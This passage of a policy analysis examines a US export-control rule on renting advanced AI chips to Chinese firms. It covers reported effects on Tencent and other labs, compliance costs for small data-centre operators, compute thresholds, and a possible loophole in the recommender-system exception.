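Chinese companies say the rule is already affecting them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Moonshot warned that losing overseas capacity could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Alibaba said it might lower its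 long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

These statements fit ChinaTalk's view that rentals matter a great deal, but they are not measurements. A company can blame the rule for a late model when something else caused the delay, and three weeks is very little time for the rule to delay a training run.

BIS does not appear to have published any licensing decisions under § 744.24 by early December. There are also no reliable public figures on changes in rental prices, and no good evidence that Chinese tenants have moved to other countries. Section 744.24 covers Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan, which supply 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold, so tenants would gain little by moving there from Malaysia. The Business Times describes Japan as outside the new rule, but it is outside only the five-country requirement. Section 744.24 would not apply to chips rented inside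 the United States, and ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese laboratories will now try renting there.

### Costs to operators and lawful customers

Customer checks cost a small operator proportionately more than a large one. If legal advice, ownership searches and record-keeping cost $200,000 a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue for an operator that earns $100 million, but 10% for one that earns $2 million. BIS could do more of the work itself, but Tan cites assessments by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that hardware controls already strain BIS's resources.

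Small operators in the five listed countries have a further disadvantage, because they may now be unable to borrow until they have a licence that their American competitors do not need. A large American cloud company can often pay from its own cash instead of borrowing. The licence requirement therefore favours American companies, whether or not BIS intended it to.

Companies that share a building with a Chinese tenant can suffer too, because new chips meant for them may also need a licence. The Business Times quotes Olaf Groth, a Berkeley professor, who sees a possible "ripple effect" on such customers.

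All three policies require some checks on lawful customers, but monitoring intrudes the most. To deny or license a rental, the operator mainly has to know who the customer is and how many chips it has, whereas monitoring requires examining the work of many innocent tenants to find a few violators. Tan suggests limiting the strictest checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits when a renter exceeds a certain amount of computing power. That would spare most tenants, though a front company like Merbau would attract attention only through the amount of computing power it rented.

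The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that legislation on remote access would hamper adversaries but probably also limit AI development in the United States. The rule mostly avoids this problem because it does not restrict data centres inside the United States.

Ownership is also only a rough indicator of danger. A Shenzhen hospital group that wants 800 H100s to study medical scans needs its operator to get a licence, while a Dubai company with no Chinese owner can rent the same chips for almost anything except work for a restricted company. Unlike a ban, case-by-case review lets BIS approve the hospital group's use.

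The rule also limits who may have advanced chips made, and it excludes some companies because of where they are headquartered, even in friendly countries. Foundries need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight point out that designers cannot become authorised if they are headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries. This excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

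### How much the threshold and the recommender exception help

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold protects many small users, such as Chinese universities and start-ups, because 757 H100s are plenty for most research and many commercial products.

Tan's suggestion of reviewing only frontier-scale clusters would exempt far more customers from review. To complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, a customer needs about 32,500 H100s, or 515 million TPP. A threshold at that level would be 43 times the current one, and BIS would receive many fewer applications. But a company could stay below it by splitting the run between two data centres. The current threshold also covers large deployments of finished models, which ChinaTalk counts as an advantage because even distilled or stolen models need many chips to serve their users. If the aim is only to slow the training of leading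 models, the threshold could safely be several times higher.

The recommender exception could cover much ordinary commerce. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. But ByteDance also develops language models, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exception could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

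Tan suggests avoiding such judgements by restricting access according to chip type, so companies could keep using less powerful chips for streaming and storage. This would be much easier to check, but recommender systems often run on the same chips as language models. BIS will therefore have to decide what evidence of purpose it accepts. If a signed statement from ByteDance is enough, its operators may be able to continue operating in Johor much as before.
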